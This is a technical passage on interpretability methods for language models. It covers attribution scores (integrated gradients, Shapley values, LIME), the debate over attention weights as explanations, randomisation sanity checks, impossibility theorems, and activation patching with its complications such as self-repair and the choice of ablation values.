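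That assumption fails where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose a classifier's output is the number of words of praise in a review, capped at 1. "A superb, moving film" contains two such words, so a small change to either has no effect on the output and both gradients are zero, even though those words are the only reason for the positive verdict. Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among the known failings of gradient methods.

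Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with it. The researcher chooses a baseline input $\tilde{x}$ that stands for the absence of information, such as vectors of zeros, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. She averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

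In practice, a sum over a modest number of points replaces the integral. The path passes through the region where the output was still rising, so "superb" and "moving" get half the credit each. The scores also have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$$

Integrated gradients give scores that add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. Changing the baseline changes that difference, and no rule determines which baseline is right for a sentence. The method also averages gradients at points between the baseline and the input. In text, a point between two word vectors usually doesn't correspond to any word, so the network was never trained on such inputs.

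### Removing words

Deleting a token and recording the change in output avoids gradients, but redundancy is still a problem. Deleting either "superb" or "moving" changes nothing as long as the other word is still there.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this by considering every combination of words:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

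Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present. Imagine adding the words one at a time in a random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when word $i$ is added. These scores are complete too. The SHAP method made them popular in machine learning, but *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear what should replace a missing word, and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of words. A sentence of 20 words has over a million subsets, so software has to approximate the scores. One shortcut, gradient SHAP, averages gradient-based scores at several points between a baseline and the input, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

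LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. The researcher deletes random sets of words, runs the network on each altered text $z$, and chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to texts close to the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. As Palikhe and colleagues note, LIME's scores need not add up to the network's actual output.

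### Two networks that read "not bad"

The made-up scores below show how two sentiment networks might rate the sentence "The film was not bad". A positive score means a favourable review.

| Words present | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | −1 | 1.5 |
| "bad" only | −3 | −0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Network A has learned something about negation, since it treats "bad" as strongly negative and "not" reverses that effect. Network B adds 1.5 for "not" and subtracts 0.5 for "bad", whatever the other word is.

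The Shapley value of "not" in network A is the average of two changes. Adding "not" changes the score by −1 when neither word is present and by 4 when "bad" is already there, so the average is 1.5. For "bad" the changes are −3 and 2, which average to −0.5. Network B has the same Shapley values, because in an additive network each word's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score. But deleting "bad" lowers network A's score from 1 to −1 and raises network B's from 1 to 1.5, so you can't tell from the Shapley values alone whether deleting a word will raise or lower the score.

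Integrated gradients give the same two numbers for both networks if we treat presence as varying smoothly between 0 and 1. LIME also gives these numbers if it weights the four versions equally. For network A, LIME's fitted line then predicts −0.25 for the full sentence, whose real score is 1.

Deleting one word at a time does separate the two networks, since network A gets 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad". But a third network, one that started at −5 and simply added 4 for "not" and 2 for "bad", would get those scores as well, with no interaction between the words. What all these lists leave out is the interaction

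$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{not}) - f(\text{bad}) + f(\text{neither})$$

which is 5 for network A and 0 for network B. A researcher can compute this number for each pair of words, but 20 words make 190 pairs, and some interactions involve three words or more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature is inadequate even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can avoid the problem.

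Real reviews contain similar phrases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives the example of a long negative review whose key phrase is "very little positive". Huang and Chan's method highlighted the phrase, while others tended to highlight "positive" or a word near it. Highlighting the phrase is better than highlighting "positive" alone, but it still doesn't show that "little" reverses the meaning of "positive".

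### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights appear to offer an explanation without a separate attribution method, because the network already computes one for each position. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer on top assigns weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and a classifier receives the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$.

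"Attention is not Explanation" first tests whether an LSTM's attention weights rank words in the same order as gradients or the effect of deleting each word. The measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 against gradients and about 0.30 against deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was close to 0.1 for both. With an encoder that processes each word separately in place of the LSTM, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. A likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden state at a word also contains information about the words around it, so a large weight on that state isn't a large weight on the word.

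Jain and Wallace then looked for other attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one review, the word "waste" received most of the attention, and the network's output was 0.01, a clearly negative prediction. Holding everything else fixed, they found weights that focused on "was" instead and still gave an output of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They argued that highlighting either word is misleading, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible.

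In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but not the second argument. A trained network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review, and perhaps no single network would produce them all. There was also a lot of room for alternative weights, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model outputs only one number.

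In their simplest test, they made all attention weights equal and retrained the network. On news articles, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network barely needs attention, shuffling the weights should have little effect. On hospital records, where the task was to detect diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. As another baseline, they retrained the ordinary network with different random seeds. For the records without diabetes, this alone changed the attention weights a lot, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

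Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete adversarial network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while attending to different words. For each text it minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the two predictions, the second rewards distance between the two sets of attention weights, and λ sets the balance between them. On IMDb, one such network reached an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original. Its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But for the same change in predictions, attention could diverge much less than in Jain and Wallace's search over individual reviews.

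In the last test, a simpler network that looked at each word without context had to use attention weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
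| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show which words the LSTM's own prediction depended on, just as a successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe found. The adversarial networks don't prove that attention weights are misleading either, because they are different networks, and each one's weights might correctly describe its own computation. But the experiments do show that a further test is needed before concluding that the word with the most attention caused the prediction.

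Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights inside trained classifiers and measured the effect on the output. Changing larger weights tended to have a larger effect, but the relationship was noisy, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better than attention weights did.

In a transformer, a large attention weight $a_{ij}$ has little effect if the head's matrix $W_{OV}$ maps that token's vector to something close to zero. Ferrando and colleagues therefore describe measures that use the length of the whole product, $a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, rather than the weight alone. Attention weights can also be nearly the same when the outputs differ. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a language model sometimes produces a word it was told not to use. In cases where the model had the strongest tendency to produce the word, its average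 attention to the banned word in the instruction was 0.011 when it produced the word and 0.012 when it did not. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still differ between the two outcomes.

### Randomisation tests

An attribution method should at least depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of this for saliency maps, which show attribution scores as an image. The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compares the maps before and after. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights must give a new explanation. The second trains another network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels,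 so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the real task.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods failed because their maps did not depend on the network's parameters or training data. The methods were guided backpropagation, which ignores negative signals when it computes gradients, and the related guided Grad-CAM. Their maps had done well on other measures of quality, so people had mistaken convincing pictures of the input for explanations of the network.

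*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. If an image contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these images, so the original failures are weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than they seemed. Passing isn't strong evidence for a method either, because the maps from a method that reported every gradient with the wrong sign would also change whenever the weights changed.

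### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether a user can predict from attribution scores how the output will respond if she changes a feature. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

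The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must contain models that behave in any way the user wants to test inside the neighbourhood and are made of linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

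Now suppose the user wants to know whether raising the feature will raise or lower the output. She can use any rule she likes to get from the scores to an answer. Call its worst-case chance of being right about rising models the specificity, and its worst-case chance of being right about falling models the sensitivity. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

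A single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, is enough to show why. Two models can both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. The first model's output rises steadily. The second's rises to 1.2 when the feature is 0.8 and is falling when the feature reaches 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 for both, although a small increase in the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The general proof does the same with many features, by adjusting the model far from the input until the scores match.

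A worst-case theorem might describe only strange models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

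The theorem still allows reliable answers in some cases. If the model is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the user asks only about a small enough change, the plain gradient is reliable, because it measures the effect of such changes. She can also always run the model many times. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in a pixel moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

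The gradient's exemption helps little with text, because no word is a tiny distance from "bad". The proof needs features with more than a few possible values, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent, but networks A and B show that the same thing can happen with two words. In both settings, the practical advice is to decide which edits matter, make them, and run the model.

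### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In 2020 Jay DeYoung and colleagues turned such edits into a way to grade attributions, as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Let $r$ be the words that a method ranks highest in text $x$, and $p$ the probability the model gives to its original prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Researchers measure comprehensiveness by deleting the words with the highest attribution scores. A large drop in the predicted probability suggests that the prediction needed those words. They measure sufficiency by keeping only those words, and a small drop suggests that the words were enough for the prediction.

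Both can be misleading when words interact. For network A, using scores in place of probabilities, comprehensiveness is 1 − (−3) = 4 if $r$ is just "not", but only 1 if $r$ is the whole phrase "not bad". The incomplete explanation gets the higher value because deleting "not" leaves "The film was bad", which is strongly negative.

Necessary words are also different from necessary parts of a network. Deleting "boys" from "The boys near the car" can test whether the choice of verb depends on that word, but finding the part that carries the plural to the verb takes an intervention inside the network. (Researchers also compute attribution scores for a network's internal connections when they look for circuits.)

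Deleting "boys" leaves the ungrammatical "The near the car", and the model's reaction may reflect the damage to the sentence more than the loss of the plural. Replacing "boys" with "boy" removes the plural but keeps the sentence grammatical. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of a good attribution. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the altered inputs must be of a kind the model saw in training. Gradients fail the first condition because the effects of small changes don't predict the effect of a real edit, and perturbation methods fail the second. Hiding a word from BERT is acceptable under this definition because BERT was trained on text with hidden words, but most current language models were not.

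### Evaluations on large language models

A gentler alternative to deletion, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Huang and Chan found a flaw in it. A method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, and so does better at preserving the output, even if its ranking is poor. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved 0.132 for sufficiency. Four gradient-based methods kept about 20 words and achieved less than 0.09. (On this version of the measure, higher is better.)

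Huang and Chan corrected this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

They then tested eight methods and a random control on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets, and averaged the results over values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Seven scored about 0.49 to 0.51 on one model, where the random control scored 0.43, and 0.45 to 0.47 on the other, where the control scored 0.37. One of the seven was raw attention from the last layer, which did about as well as the gradient methods, a surprising result after the 2019 criticism.

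Huang and Chan's own method ranked first for comprehensiveness on both models. Random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. The models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may put the most important words in the wrong order. Huang and Chan could not tell which, and they acknowledge that zeroing word vectors still produces unnatural inputs.

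Attribution scores are even harder to grade when a model writes free text, because the model may have learned the answer in training. Suppose a prompt contains a biographical sentence, and the model repeats the fact in it. Even if the model copied the fact from the prompt, deleting the sentence might not change the output, because the model could still produce the fact without it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found this limit in every method it compared on short biographies. So if deleting a sentence doesn't change the output, the sentence wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it.

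Long answers raise another problem, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output as well as the prompt. A word in the prompt may influence the final answer only through a step of written reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) connects the scores of successive tokens in a graph and traces influence back to the prompt along its paths. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method improved on a simpler one, row attribution, in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. The average improvement was 11% on those datasets and 16% on mathematics problems. The tests altered parts of the prompt and measured the effect on the output, so they support the graph's scores for the prompt. They are much weaker evidence that the graph's paths are the steps the model took.

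## How do interventions test necessity and sufficiency?

A researcher has to change a network's activations while it runs to find out which part carries the plural from "boys" to the verb. Setting an attention head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including information unrelated to grammatical number. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different prompt, which changes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

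### Activation patching step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of one model on a pair of prompts. The clean prompt triggers the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt changes the detail that the behaviour depends on but keeps the same number of tokens, so each position in one prompt matches a position in the other.

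1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The boys near the car", and store ("cache") the activations of the components to be tested.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The boy near the car", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its activation with the stored clean one, and let the rest of the network continue from there.

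The result is usually a normalised logit difference. Let LD be the logit difference ("greet" minus "greets") in each run:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If LD is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the effect is 4/5, or 0.8. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head or layer of interest.

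The components that activation patching can find depend on the pair of prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching with activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian translation locates those that track the language. A component that does the same job on both prompts has no effect when patched, even if it is essential. For instance, if the prompts differ only in "boys" versus "boy", patching would miss a head that signals that a verb comes next.

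The result also depends on the measure. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so it can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but the effect of that amount on a probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty. The logit difference can also mislead. In the example above, a patch that only removed the model's preference between the two verbs would move LD from −2 to 0 and score 0.4, without restoring any information about the plural. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

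### Breaking, restoring and keeping only

The procedure above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, restores one part of a corrupted run. The opposite experiment, noising, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run and measures the damage. A stricter test of sufficiency starts with a clean run and corrupts everything except the part being tested.

| Experiment | Starting run | What the researcher replaces | What success shows |
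|---|---|---|---|
| Break | Clean | The part | Necessity: the behaviour suffers without the part's clean value |
| Restore | Corrupted | The part | Sufficiency to restore: the part's clean value brings the behaviour back |
| Keep only | Clean | Everything except the part | Sufficiency alone: the part preserves the behaviour without clean help from the rest |

A part passes a restoration test more easily than a keep-only test, because a restored activation contains the results of all the earlier clean computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron's activation makes the model predict "Prize" again.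 But the neuron needs the head to produce that activation, so keeping only the neuron fails because it has to compute its activation from corrupted inputs. Breaking one part at a time finds the head, the neuron and both word vectors.

A restoring patch that copies enough of a model's activations can succeed whatever the model has learned. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study prompts that teach a model arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then copied the attention keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, from a run on the swapped prompt into a run on the original. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, this patch reproduced the effect of the swap exactly.

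Patching in the new prompt's keys and values at the label tokens had to reproduce the new prompt's output, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens. With the patch in place, every other position computes exactly what it computes on the new prompt. This would also be true of an untrained transformer, so the perfect score only confirms that the patching code works. More restricted patches were informative. Patching only the values at the label tokens, and only in layers 21 to 29, reproduced 86% of the effect, which suggests that the model reads the labels' identity in those layers.

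Patching a single direction of a hidden state instead of the whole vector can also mislead researchers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a patch can have the intended effect even when the model doesn't use that direction for the concept.

### Two networks with redundant or dependent units

Two tiny networks show why a researcher needs to both break and restore. They are again called A and B, but they are simpler than the sentiment networks of the last section. Each has three hidden units, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and all three equal a property $a$ that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the subject is plural. The networks differ only in how they use the units:

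$$\text{A: } y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_3) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } y = h_1 \times h_3$$

Both networks output $a$, and neither uses $h_2$. The table gives the results for $a = 1$, taking one unit at a time and using zero as both the baseline and the replacement value.

| Evidence | $h_1$ or $h_3$ in A | $h_1$ or $h_3$ in B | $h_2$ in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for $a$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
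| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output after ablating the unit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output after restoring only this unit in an all-zero run | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe cannot distinguish any of the units, including $h_2$, which neither network uses. Integrated gradients, which average the slope between the baseline and the input, rule out $h_2$ but give the two networks the same scores. In A, the slope for $h_1$ is 1 until the units reach 0.5, then 0 because the output has reached its cap. In B, the slope rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5 in both networks.

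Ablation makes $h_1$ look as irrelevant as $h_2$ in network A, because $h_3$ alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Restoration has the same blind spot in network B, where $h_1$ achieves nothing without $h_3$. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with logic gates: breaking parts one at a time finds both inputs to an AND gate, and restoring them one at a time finds both inputs to an OR gate. (The plain gradient separates A from B here, but in A it also makes $h_1$ and $h_3$ look like $h_2$.)

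Doing both experiments on one unit also measures how much it interacts with the rest. Write $f(h_1, h_3)$ for the output. The damage from breaking $h_1$, minus the gain from restoring it, is

$$[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] - [f(1,0) - f(0,0)]$$

This is the same interaction that attribution scores did not capture for "not" and "bad". It is −1 for the redundant units in A and 1 for the mutually dependent units in B. If breaking and restoring a component have equal effects, its interactions with the rest of the model are absent or cancel out on that pair of prompts.

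Neither number shows which other component is involved, so the researcher also has to patch groups of components. Ablating $h_1$ and $h_3$ together reduces the output to 0 in both networks, and restoring them together brings it back to 1. The pair therefore passes three of the tests that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires for strong evidence of a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the circuit alone preserves it. The remaining requirement is that the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the circuit. In A, $h_1$ alone passes the restoring and keep-only tests but fails the ablation test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling such a component "the mechanism", since another one may work equally well.

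### Self-repair in language models

In network A, removing $h_1$ does not change $h_3$, but in language models, later components can change their outputs after an ablation and make up for some of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose an input.

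To find out why, McGrath and colleagues remeasured every later layer's contribution after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late feedforward blocks, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely word, reduced it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation alone would therefore show less than a third of what such a layer contributes.

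A two-part model from the same study shows how far this can go. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the intact model, the whole output comes from $x$. But when an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ instead, and $y$ stays the same. The ablation would give the same result if the output had never depended on $x$.

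An earlier study found backup heads in GPT-2 small, and its researchers suspected that dropout caused them. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and also showed self-repair, so self-repair must have another cause, at least in that model. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component, which would favor robustness, but they call this conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define

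$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct word's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head used to add 0.5 to the logit and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, then the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

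Part of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the final vector becomes logits, the model divides it by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

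If a word has a logit of 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the head's contribution without any later component compensating. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as rough because these fractions are hard to measure.

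More of the repair comes from neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved vary with the text. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found that no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the words.

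These explanations clarify self-repair, but they also make it harder to say what a head's "true" effect is. An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no text would produce, so some of the effects that follow may be artifacts of the experiment. According to Rushing and Nanda, searches for circuits still work reasonably well because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included in the circuit or left out of it.

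### Scoring components together

Researchers can deal with backups by stopping them from responding. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) take this idea from the philosophy of causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

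In a network, the experimenter patches a set of components and holds some later components, the witnesses, at their clean values. Let $Y$ be the logit difference, $M$ the patched set and $W$ the witnesses. The damage is

$$Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean};\; M \text{ corrupted},\; W \text{ held at clean values})$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some heads, called name movers, copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over when the name movers are ablated. Without witnesses, the backups had a necessity score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, which reverses their roles in the intact model. After averaging over different choices of witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

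A model has too many sets of components to test them all, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form over 10,000 pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train a ranking of the heads, using a method called JuntaLearner. Every head gets an adjustable score. At each step the program draws several sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores, then patches each set and measures the damage. It then raises the scores of heads whose inclusion increases the damage. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup are often in the same set. They shrink as training continues, which helps separate important heads from those that were merely in the same sets.

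The tests of the rankings covered five tasks in each of three models, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Kill" is the damage from patching the top heads, as a share of the damage from patching all heads. "Faithfulness" is how well the top heads preserve the behaviour when the other heads change. "Net" is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. The subtraction matters because a component can be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, with extra weight for small circuits, and the best possible score is 1.

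| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen per task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head alone | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

With one setting per model, the method is barely better than patching heads one at a time. The top row's higher scores are inflated because it uses the settings that scored highest on each measure. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it had mixed effects with a net improvement. So the witnesses explain the name-mover puzzle well, but the improvement in the rankings came mostly from patching heads in sets. The clearest practical gain is speed on Llama, the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching of every head took 97. On the smaller models, training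 was slower than exact patching.

Ablating heads one at a time can also miss their importance when no backup heads compensate, because many weak contributions can add up. In the label task, Gao and Gao measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (natural-log units). For one-token labels, this equals the logit difference. They identified "reader" heads, which look back at the labels whose examples resemble the new sentence. Ablating any one reader in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats. Ablating twenty readers together on new prompts lowered it by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. The group is therefore necessary for the full margin, although no single reader is necessary in the intact model.

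### Choosing the replacement value

Each of these experiments replaces the original activation, usually with zero, the component's average over a set of texts (mean ablation) or its value on another text (resample ablation). Patching from a matched corrupted prompt is a controlled form of resampling.

Networks A and B show how much this choice can matter. Suppose again that $a = 1$ in the clean run, and that $a$ is 0 and 1 equally often in the data, so each unit's mean is 0.5. For resampling, all replacement values in a run come from the same random input. The table gives the average output for resampling.

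| Replacement | A, only $h_1$ replaced | B, only $h_1$ replaced | A, all units replaced | B, all units replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Resampled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we replace units' values with their mean, network A outputs 1 even when none of its units contains information about $a$. A keep-only test would then give a perfect score at $a = 1$ to every set of units, including the empty one. This also sets the replaced units to 0.5, a value they never have on a real input.

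Heimersheim and Nanda prefer mean ablation to zero ablation, since zero is not a special value for a model's activations, but they generally recommend using activations from a corrupted prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of prompts, but warns that it pushes activations outside their normal range. Resampling uses activations that occur in practice, but the random text they come from adds its own information, which makes single results noisy. To reduce this noise, McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

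Rushing and Nanda compared replacing a head's output with zero, its mean or a resampled value in Pythia-160M. For one head in the last layer, they tested the 2% of words on which it contributed most. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of these words with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero, so each method caused some artificial repair. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads because they show the effect well, and zero ablation was less extreme elsewhere.

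How a researcher corrupts the prompt can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum") with adding random noise to its vector. An influential study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle feedforward blocks. Zhang and Nanda found the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it largely disappeared when they swapped words. Across the variants they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

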